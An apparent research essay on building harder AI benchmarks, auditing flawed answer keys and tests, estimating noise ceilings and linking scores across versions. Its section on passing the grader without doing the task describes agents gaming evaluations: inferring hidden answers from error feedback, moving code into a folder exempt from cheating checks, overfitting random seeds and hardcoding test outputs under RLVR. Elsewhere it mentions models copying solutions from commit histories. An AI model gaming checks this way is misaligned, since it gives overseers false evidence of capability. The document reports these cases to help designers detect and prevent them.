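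*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious system. An agent, Claude Sonnet 5, writes new problems and, after every round, revises the program that produces them. It gets a higher reward when two test models, itself and GPT-5.4, score low on average and far apart. Each new problem comes with a program that checks the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters using AIME problems. When they asked for new problems without trying them on any model, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved all of them, compared with 90% of the originals. When they added feedback but kept the generating program fixed, it solved 82%, and with the full system it solved 32%. A model evidently can't tell in advance which of its problems will be hard, so someone has to test them.

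After ten rounds of writing programming problems, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 58.6% to 29.3%, while the score of Claude Sonnet 5, the author, had gone from 83.5% to 83.9%. This may be another case of the author's limit, but there is a simpler explanation. The reward includes the gap between the two models' scores, so the author could increase it by writing problems that it solves and GPT-5.4 doesn't. An author's own score shouldn't affect its reward, at least if the benchmark will later be used to rank that author.

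Many of the new problems also had faults. Claude Opus 5 compared them with their seeds and judged that only 70% were well formed, tested real reasoning and had checking programs that couldn't be fooled. Some tested a different skill from their seeds. One seed problem was to find a list of numbers that, multiplied by the entries of a given list, add up to zero. After nine rounds, the task was to read a faulty checking program and find an input that exploits the fault, which appears only when the list has an odd length above 1,000 and contains a repeated number. That may be harder, but a score on it is weak evidence of skill at the original mathematics.

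### Setting a problem that one can't solve

A model can write problems beyond its own ability to solve if it starts from the answer. For example, it can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product. Multiplying is far easier than factoring, so the model would fail its own problem if it didn't already have the primes. The generators for sudoku and integration problems also start from the answer and build the problem from it.

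*BenchEvolver* shows that a language model can do something similar with less rigid problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the problems and the reference solutions in the hard set, but solved only 56.8% of the problems when given just the statements. It is easier to change a working program and describe the result than to find the program from the description. Checking was also easier than solving, because the brute-force solver only had to handle small inputs and could be slow, while a competitor's program has to be fast enough for large ones.

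If the verifier is reliable, an author can also make repeated attempts, because one success shows that a problem can be solved even if the author nearly always fails it. In the arena of Minn and colleagues, a bug that the author finds one time in ten has a 10% chance of passing the single self-repair session. With 20 sessions and only one success required, the chance would be 88%. The self-repair sessions cost $158 in the whole tournament, so 20 times as many would have cost about $3,200. The secret tests would have to be very good, because a wrong repair would also have 20 chances to pass.

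These methods fail when the author can find the answer only by solving the problem and has no easier way to check it. Suppose a model writes hard mathematics questions and answers 60% of them correctly. If its wrong answers go into the key, a perfect solver will score only 60%, because it will be marked wrong on every question the author got wrong. Asking the same model again removes careless mistakes but not misunderstandings, which it is likely to repeat.

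A check that is easy to run may also cover only part of the problem. A brute-force solver can confirm the answers for a list of ten numbers but not for a list of 100,000, so a reference solution that fails only on long lists will pass. Minn and colleagues propose a check in which the author knows there is a bug. That would prove that the bug can be repaired, but not that a careful reviewer could be expected to notice it.

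For many important kinds of reasoning, a model can't write a problem by working backwards from a known answer, and no program can check the solution. For example, to write a question about which of two experiments would better test a theory, a model needs good scientific judgment to know which choice is right. A model can still suggest such questions, but their difficulty is limited by what the model, or the people who review its answers, can judge correctly.

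## Checking that hard problems are correct and fairly graded

A few wrong answer keys can do much more harm to a hard test than to an easy one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate problems are unsound, meaning that correct work is marked wrong because of a wrong key, a bad grader or a misleading question. A strong model passes 95% of the sound problems and 5% of the unsound ones. On average, it fails 47.5 of the 950 sound problems and 47.5 of the 50 unsound ones. If the maintainer keeps only the problems the model failed, half of the new test is unsound.

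The share grows as models improve, because they fail fewer sound problems and still fail nearly all the unsound ones.

| Sound problems the model passes | Sound problems kept | Unsound problems kept | Unsound share of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

Stricter selection makes this worse. If two models each pass 95% of the sound problems and their failures are independent, both will fail only about two sound problems, along with 45 unsound ones. Requiring one model to fail a problem many times has the same effect, because a wrong answer key makes the model fail every time.

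### Two programming benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and changes the code to address it. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that were originally written to check the developers' own solution. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

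OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

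In 49 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function by the name "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description omitted. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others that the developers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

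The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, which puts the noise ceiling at about 83.6% if the other tasks are sound. The best model scored less than three points below that. Models can also pass unsound tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had this parameter, so it had probably seen the solution or the release notes in training.

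OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

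The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, even though OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, which suggests a maximum score near 70%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are not broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

Part of the explanation is that some faults help models. Tests that check too little accept incomplete solutions as well as correct ones. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Leaving those tasks out of the calculation raises the ceiling to 75–77%. Models may have passed other faulty tasks by guessing the unstated requirements or by finding the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some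 models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned of these faults the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. It used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found that many tests barely checked the required feature. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required a wrong answer because the original developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their tests along with the mistake.

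### Audits of science questions

Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions in much the same way as the worked example, and later audits found many errors that its reviewers had missed. In one audit, the research organization FutureHouse concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong (cited in Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*).

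To audit the physics questions, Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions. It was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of them. Physicists reviewed those 98 and attributed the failure to the question or its official answer in 86 cases, to the grader in four and to the model in only eight. In one case the official solution had the right formula but a mistake in the final arithmetic, giving $-\sqrt{2}$ instead of $2-\sqrt{2}$.

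Removing the 86 questions raised the model's average score from 47.3% (about 96 of 202 questions) to 78.7% (about 91 of 116), although the model didn't answer more questions correctly. The noise ceiling of the original set was only about 57%, so the original score, which looked like a failure, was close to the maximum.

The corrected score is probably somewhat too high. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so a bad question stayed in the test if the model's answer matched the wrong answer in the key. Reviewing only these questions also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, just as selecting test questions that a model fails puts that model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6-Sol was level with Claude Fable 5 before the audit and led by three points afterwards. A fairer audit would also include questions that each of the other models failed, and some that all the models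 passed.

Sometimes the grader is wrong even though the question is sound. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems up to olympiad level, Ansari and colleagues found that the grader was wrong in 40 of the 56 cases they reviewed. It compared the written form of the answers, so it gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ when the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, they reviewed 74 rejected answers and attributed 48 to the grader, 26 to the questions and none to the model.

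Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, avoided most of this by asking for numerical answers. Their 50 unpublished problems come from current research in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day. If a problem's natural answer was a formula, they gave the model values for every quantity, so the grader only had to compare numbers.

GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly. At first the researchers thought it had made several more errors, but the experts who had supplied those problems then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. For such problems, a disagreement with a strong model is a good reason to recheck the answer key. But if the model and the expert make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a recheck.

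Astra's one failure may also be partly due to the problem itself, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution plays on the terms of the question. After the final runs, they found that two other problems did not specify some conventions, so they accepted every convention the models had used.

### How well the checks work

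The best protection against a wrong answer key is a second solver who works without seeing it. Suppose an author gets 10% of the answers wrong, an independent solver also gets 10% wrong, and the maintainer keeps only the problems on which they agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, at most about 1% of the remaining answers are wrong. If the solver repeats half of the author's mistakes, about 6% are wrong. Using a second solver who works differently therefore matters more than using many solvers. This is why *BenchEvolver* compares a reference solution with a slow brute-force program written only from the problem statement.

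Ansari and colleagues asked independent specialists to solve CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics problems whose official answers are secret. The specialists solved 56. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% when graded against their answers, before any repairs to the problems' wording. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for the model on all 70 problems. The 14 omitted problems alone can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all of them. Different tools and graders may explain some of it. The specialists could also use AI tools, so their answers may share some of the model's mistakes.

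Comparing a reference solution with a correct brute-force program on small inputs catches frequent errors. If the solution is wrong on 1% of small inputs, testing 300 random ones misses the error only about 5% of the time. Errors that occur only on large inputs still get through.

Repeated solvability checks show whether a task's verifier accepts at least one solution. When Minn and colleagues repeated their self-repair sessions, the author repaired its own bug all three times on 35 of the 44 tasks, twice on eight and never on one. The task with no repairs may have been included by luck. Even a task that passes every time can have tests that reject other valid solutions.

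To measure that error, Minn and colleagues read 50 of the 158 losing attempts that had failed only the secret tests. The solver had missed the bug in 45 of them, three were valid repairs that the tests wrongly rejected, and two were unclear. The rate of wrongful rejection was 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 16%. All three wrongful rejections came from two tasks whose tests required a particular error type or option. If the rate holds for all 158, nine or ten of the 1,219 contested turns were wrongly rejected, which hardly affects the average. It matters more at the top of the ranking, where GPT-5.5 lost only two turns and a single wrongful rejection would be half of its failures.

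Expert review is necessary but far from reliable. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 faulty tasks got through. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, two physicists reviewed 196 of the rejected answers and agreed on what was at fault in only 71% of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, they disagreed in 13 cases about whether the question or the model was wrong. Even if the model was wrong in all 13, faulty questions would still account for at least 73 of its 98 failures.

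The physicists also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them too ready to agree with the model. OpenAI reduced this risk on SWE-Bench Pro by having its engineers form their own opinion of a task before seeing the automated analysis.

A formal proof checker such as Lean is the strictest verifier, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. However, it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a true statement into a false one or a hard problem into a trivial one. People who know both the mathematics and the language therefore have to review the statement, even though nobody needs to review the proof. None of the audits described here measured how often such translation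 errors occur.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, one solves a programming task properly and three others recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs. All four pass, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73. Training then reinforces each of the three false solutions as strongly as the real one. As training continues, exploiting a weakness in the grader can therefore raise the score more than better reasoning does.

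Agents can also find such weaknesses during a single test if they get feedback and many attempts. For *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, submitting solutions and receiving scores. During development, the researchers stress-tested the tasks and read the run records to find scores that didn't reflect the intended skill. The table gives four examples.

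| Task | How the agent raised its score | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder | Calculated the hidden answers from the reported errors | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best solution that used physics |
| Program synthesis | Moved code that relied on a source of answers into a folder exempt from the cheating checks | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best solution of the intended kind |
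| Play NetHack, a dungeon game | Removed a fixed random seed and submitted 311 times | 1,501 at best | 484 on average |
| Make a simulated robot walk | Optimized for the one random seed that the grader used | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 other episodes |

In the fluid task, harmless-looking feedback gave away the answers. If an agent guesses 0 and the grader reports an error of 7, the answer is 7 or −7. If a guess of 1 then gives an error of 6, the answer is 7. The agent made more than 400 submissions and ended up with a table of answers.

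Designers can detect such cases by measuring the same skill in a way the agent couldn't optimize for, as in the last column. A large gap between the best and average scores suggests luck, and a score that collapses on new random seeds suggests overfitting. A score far above every ordinary solution is only a reason to look closer, because the agent may have found a better method. Somebody still has to read the highest-scoring runs to see how they worked, so audits should cover successes as well as failures. Both of OpenAI's audits and the physics audit of Humanity's Last Exam concentrated on tasks that models failed or that a filter had flagged.

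Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks, so the benchmark's results don't include these scores. They also gave agents less detailed feedback, limited the number of submissions, graded games and robots on several hidden seeds, and cut off internet access for tasks with public answers. The grader runs in a separate container that the agent can't read or change. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this setup doesn't stop every attack.

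### Estimating the noise ceiling

If a share $b$ of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work, the noise ceiling is $1-b$. The simplest way to estimate it is to audit a random sample of $m$ tasks. If 15 of 100 are unsound, the ceiling is about 85%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} = 3.6 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% range runs from about 78% to 92%, which is too wide to tell whether a model at 83% can still improve. Narrowing it to three percentage points either way would take about 540 audited tasks.

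A maintainer can do better by sampling failures and successes separately, because most unsound tasks are among the failures. Suppose that the best model fails 100 of 500 tasks and passes 400. Reviewers audit 50 from each group and find 30 unsound tasks among the failures and one among the successes. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

$$b = 0.2 \times \frac{30}{50} + 0.8 \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.136,$$

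so the ceiling is 86.4%. Its standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for a simple random sample of 100 tasks. Auditing only the failures would give the first term alone and a ceiling of 88%. Treating the failures as typical of the whole benchmark would be a much worse mistake, since it would put the ceiling at 40%.

SWE-bench Verified fits this method well. OpenAI audited all 138 tasks in the difficult group, so that part has no sampling error. It did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution. If the tests for 2% of these 362 tasks still reject some correct solutions, the ceiling falls from 83.6% to 82.2%. The best score, 80.9%, was less than three points below either ceiling, so SWE-bench Verified was due for replacement under the rule for retiring a benchmark that has to detect three-point gaps.

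The calculation should leave out tasks whose only fault is that they accept bad work, since these inflate scores rather than lower the ceiling. The maintainer should publish the share of such tasks separately. Reviewers will disagree about some tasks, so the maintainer should calculate the ceiling twice, first counting the disputed tasks as sound and then as unsound. If the leading model's score lies between the two results, the maintainer has to settle the disputed tasks before deciding whether the test needs harder problems or just better answer keys.

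## Changing the kind of task or the way it is scored

Most of the tests described so far consist of text questions that an expert can answer within a few hours, with answers that are easy to grade. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI argued that this kind of test is obsolete. Its main example is GPQA, a set of science questions that took unusually long to saturate but now has. Epoch AI recommends that a new test give up at least one of four things: text as the only medium, short tasks, easy grading, or the expectation that human experts do better than AI. It considers all four kinds of test far from saturated, though they take more time and money to make. Of these changes, only giving up easy grading removes the verifier that RLVR needs.

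### Images, longer tasks and human graders

Epoch AI's staff tried out a test with images. They labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models were right about 40% of the time, on a task people can probably do in well under half an hour. One person can make a test like this in about a week, and a program can grade it by comparing step numbers. But it is just as easy to train on, because a developer could draw thousands of pieces of furniture with computer graphics and would know the right steps in advance. The test stays hard only while models are worse with pictures than with text.

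Length alone doesn't keep a test hard either. Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, which requires a model to track a large amount of data in its prompt. Earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI expects more from long software projects and games. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), models play xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from 119 starting positions and have to play each one out instead of naming a good move. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of attempts. RLVR can use such games for training because a program can check who won, but the model has to finish a whole game to earn one reward.

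Long tasks cost more to run, which tempts maintainers to use only a few. In the xiangqi study, Gemini's score ranged from 3.3% to 43.3% when recalculated from random sets of ten positions. With sets of 100, the range was 19.7% to 24.3%, but those sets overlapped heavily because they were drawn from only 119 positions. On 100 new positions, the score would vary by about six points either way.

Professional work can combine long tasks with specialized knowledge. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel tested agents in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those tasks can't yet distinguish between most models. Safety filters stopped certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, so some of the low scores don't reflect ability. Kan and colleagues needed 14 specialized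 data partners to build the test. They credit recent progress in specialized benchmarks largely to start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, so developers can also buy the expertise behind such tests for training.

For tasks that no program can grade, Epoch AI suggests using existing systems in which people judge one another's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 IMO graded AI solutions. First Proof (2026), a non-profit organization, does this for research mathematics. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours to work on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Grading at most 50 answers therefore took 60 days of expert time, and each new system requires more grading.

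GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each solved two more than in the previous batch, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Scores rose even though RLVR can't train directly on the judgment of human experts. Models may learn much of what they need from mathematics that a program can check. The writing has more room for improvement, since the experts found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten answers.

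### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, unlike the older FrontierMath test, whose problems have known answers. Epoch AI expanded Open Problems to 50 problems in July 2026.

Some mathematical objects are much easier to check than to find, so a program can check solutions that nobody has found yet. One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill the grid, far too many to search, but a verifier only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI after a team of three people and Claude found such a matrix.

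The need for a verifier limits what the test can cover. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges a bias towards problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, which AI may be especially good at. A verifier can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, so even a perfect model might solve only 30 of the 50. Epoch AI included one problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, although mathematicians had no consensus on whether that was possible.

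Epoch AI tries each problem four times with every major new model. It retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later models could find the solution in their training data. It doesn't publish percentage scores, only a growing list of solved problems, and that list depends on judgment. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it removed two problems because their verifiers would have missed too many correct solutions. It also removed two of the problems AI had solved, including the first, after deciding that they weren't important enough. Those decisions may be right, but a maintainer who reconsiders a problem's importance only after a model solves it will understate progress.

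Deciding when to credit AI with a solution is also difficult. Epoch AI at first counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously, then found that people were solving problems by directing AI step by step. In September 2026 it added the label "human + AI" for solved problems that probably would have stayed unsolved without AI.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, makes models easier to compare by using a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. The list contains 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the checker can accept a solution even if the conjecture is false. However, a model can also fail because it can't translate a correct argument into Lean. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6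 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable resolved none.

A score of 3% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the test doesn't show which of the other four models is best. Even Astra's lead isn't significant, since it rests on two problems and a clean lead needs at least six to be significant. The score also depends on the budget. In further attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra resolved three more conjectures. It disproved one of them for $405, just above the normal limit.

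Once someone resolves a conjecture, later models may have seen the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping such conjectures and comparing all models on the rest. This would bring back the bias from selecting problems that one model fails. Without the five conjectures that Astra resolved, its recorded score would be zero out of 63, and an equally good new model that happened to resolve two of those 63 would look better. Older models should therefore keep their original scores, with the date and the list of problems that were open at the time.

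These tests are hard to use for RLVR even though they come with verifiers. If every rollout fails, the model learns nothing, and once one succeeds, the problem is no longer open. At $300 per attempt, a training step with 512 rollouts, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, would also cost about $154,000. But developers can train on easier, related problems. Epoch AI checks its verifiers on versions with known solutions and sells access to the verifiers, so far only to OpenAI.

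### What the solutions of 2026 mean for testing

AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom mention the unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models in November. Solving an open problem can show that a model does better than every human, which a test with human answers can't. But each problem can show this only once, and the only possible scores are solved and unsolved. Before November, nobody could have used the Riemann hypothesis to find out which of two failing models was closer to a proof.

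A large collection of open problems gives a smoother score, but the score depends heavily on which problems are in it. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems posed to the model, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%. Since the model did not become five times worse between the two, most of the difference must come from the choice of problems and what counted as a result.

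Fame is also a poor measure of difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solving a famous problem may take only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A maintainer can sort open problems by importance, as Epoch AI does in four tiers, but can't know how hard they are until someone solves them.

### Scores without a maximum

Optimization tasks are scored numerically instead of as pass or fail, so models can keep improving after they beat the best human. Epoch AI names three such tests. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can train other models after their pretraining, ALE-Bench measures how well it can write programs that search for good solutions under constraints, and AlgoTune measures how much it can speed up numerical software. On PostTrainBench, for instance, Epoch AI sees no reason for scores to stop at the human result of 51.1%.

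These scores can still level off. Every program has a fastest possible version, even if nobody knows it, and models close to that limit will be hard to tell apart. The ranking can also depend on how the speed-ups are averaged. If a model makes one program 100 times faster and leaves nine others unchanged, its ordinary average speed-up is 10.9 times, but its geometric mean, which treats each doubling alike, is 1.6 times. One lucky discovery could therefore decide a ranking that uses the ordinary average.

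RLVR can train on tasks with no maximum score even more easily than on questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose four rollouts make a program 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 times as fast. With speed as the reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.13, −0.60, +0.20 and +1.53. If the reward instead depended only on reaching a pass mark of 1.0, all four would pass and the model would learn nothing. A task with no maximum score therefore stays useful for both training and testing, and it shows progress from training for longer than an ordinary test does.

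### Getting more from easy questions

A maintainer can require more consistent answers to easy questions instead of writing harder ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) does this with 544 easy questions, grouped into families of one original and three variations. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a family only if it is consistently right across repeated attempts and variations.

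The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. Much of the fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right with probability $p$ each time, the chance that all $k$ attempts are right, which researchers write as pass^k, is

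$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

With four attempts, strict scoring turns 98% into 92% and 96% into 85%. The gap between the two models grows from two points to seven, but the noise grows too. With 136 families, both gaps are about 1.9 standard errors, so the strict score doesn't separate these models any better than the ordinary average of the same answers.

Strict scoring adds information when models fail in different ways. A model that always fails the same 4% of questions and a model that has a 4% chance of failing each question both average 96%. Under the strict rule with four attempts, the first still scores 96%, while the second drops to 85%. Tests of longer tasks show large differences of this kind.

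| Test | Model | Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Business workflows | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| Engineering simulations | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Xiangqi | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 38.7% | 5.9% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports the workflow results, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the engineering results. In the workflow test, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on success in all 20 attempts, at 46.9%. The 20-attempt score is more relevant to users who need unattended work. The workflow results suggest that many models don't yet reliably catch odd mistakes during larger tasks. Epoch AI suspects that AI systems will catch them, and that such mistakes on simple questions therefore matter less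 in practice.

The strict rule also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key, because one wrong answer can invalidate a whole family. If 2% of the 544 answers were wrong and the errors were randomly distributed, about 8% of the families would contain an error. The noise ceiling would then be about 92%, close to the leader's current score. Kelly and colleagues chose original questions on which at least one of five models had erred in four attempts, which also favors questions whose listed answers are wrong. The maintainers should therefore check the roughly ten families that GPT-6.2 Astra failed before making the test harder.

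RLVR suits this kind of test well because the answers are short and checkable, and because most training runs mainly make a model more consistent at what it can already do. At a success rate of 98%, a group of 16 rollouts still contains a failure 28% of the time. Tasks with pictures may stay hard for longer, since they account for 73% of the wrong answers and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Google DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

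### Reviving a saturated test with a judge

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions and the models' answers and changes only the scoring. For each question, GPT-5.5 sorts the answers of eight models into rough tiers and then compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. It judges each pair on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and on a checklist that becomes more detailed after each round. For a function that must accept only integers, for example, the checklist came to include whether the code rejects 3.0.

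The researchers compared SEAL's rankings with those from judging every possible pair. The rank correlation was 0.95 on HumanEval, 0.83 on GSM8K, 1.00 on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and 0.98 on BFCL-v2 (a test of using software tools). SEAL ranked the same model first on all four benchmarks with fewer than half the calls to the judge. On HumanEval it cost $59 instead of $174. SEAL's scores spread the models 10.5 times as far apart as the original scores did on GSM8K and 2.1 times as far on HumanEval, but only 0.8 times as far on BFCL-v2.

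These results show that the tournament can replace judging every pair and needs fewer comparisons. They don't show that the ranking is right, because GPT-5.5 was the judge in both cases. On GSM8K, SEAL ranked GPT-5 seventh of eight, although GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy. The eight models were less than three problems apart, so accuracy can't establish their true order. But SEAL also rewards clear and complete explanations, so its ranking may reflect how models write instead of how well they reason. When the judge finds a real error, such as code that accepts 3.0, the maintainer can add a unit test for it and return to a verifier that scores every model the same way.

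### How much reliability the new tests give up

The old reasoning tests had many short questions and gave nearly the same score when repeated. Critics can fairly object that long or loosely graded tasks are less repeatable. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), one agent that diagnosed software failures scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same cases, so comparing agents on single runs could easily put the wrong one first. Results on these tasks also depend more on the harness and the budget, as the gap between Astra and ProofCouncil shows.

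How serious this is depends on the size of the gap the test has to detect. With one attempt per task, and without pairing the results, about 40 tasks are enough to reliably separate a model that solves 30% from one that solves 60%. Separating 95% from 98% on an old test takes about 580 questions. A small test of long tasks can therefore show progress between model generations better than a large saturated one.

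It is much worse at ranking the top models of the same generation. Distinguishing a model that scores 40% from one that scores 45% takes about 1,500 tasks, which at $300 per attempt would cost some $460,000 for each model. First Proof has ten problems per batch, so its scores can't show which of two similar systems is better, however carefully the experts grade the answers. To rank similar systems, evaluators still need many short tasks with reliable verifiers. According to Epoch AI, these short tests are also worth keeping because they can help show whether poor reasoning caused a model to fail a long task.

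## Comparing scores after the test has changed

When a test is made harder, its new scores can't be compared directly with its old ones. A model that scores 60% on this year's version may be better than one that scored 90% on last year's. Linking puts both scores on one scale, but it works only if the two versions share some questions or were given to some of the same models.

### Linking through shared questions

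Suppose a maintainer replaces most of a test with harder questions but keeps three old ones. An old model took only the old version, and a new model takes only the new one. Each model attempts every question in its version 100 times. For simplicity, assume that the unshared questions within each version are equally hard.

| Questions | Old model, old version | New model, new version |
|---|---|---|
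| Shared question A | 77% | 88% |
| Shared question B | 67% | 79% |
| Shared question C | 55% | 71% |
| Unshared questions | 90% | 60% |

The Rasch model turns a success rate $p$ into the distance between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$:

$$\theta - b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The calculation then has four steps:

1. The scale needs a zero, so let the unshared questions of the old version have difficulty 0. The old model's 90% on them gives it an ability of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$.
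2. The old model's results give the difficulty of the shared questions. For A, this is $2.20 - \ln(0.77/0.23) = 0.99$. B comes out at 1.49 and C at 2.00.
3. The new model's results on the same questions give its ability. A implies $0.99 + \ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.98$, B implies 2.81 and C implies 2.89, for an average of 2.90.
4. The new model's 60% on the new questions puts their difficulty at $2.90 - \ln(0.6/0.4) = 2.49$.

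The new model, at 2.90, is therefore better than the old one, at 2.20. The new model would score about 95% on the questions that appear only in the old test, and the old model would score about 43% on those that appear only in the new one.

With only two models, the comparison depends entirely on three questions. The gap of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.20 from random variation between attempts alone, and three other questions might have given a different gap.

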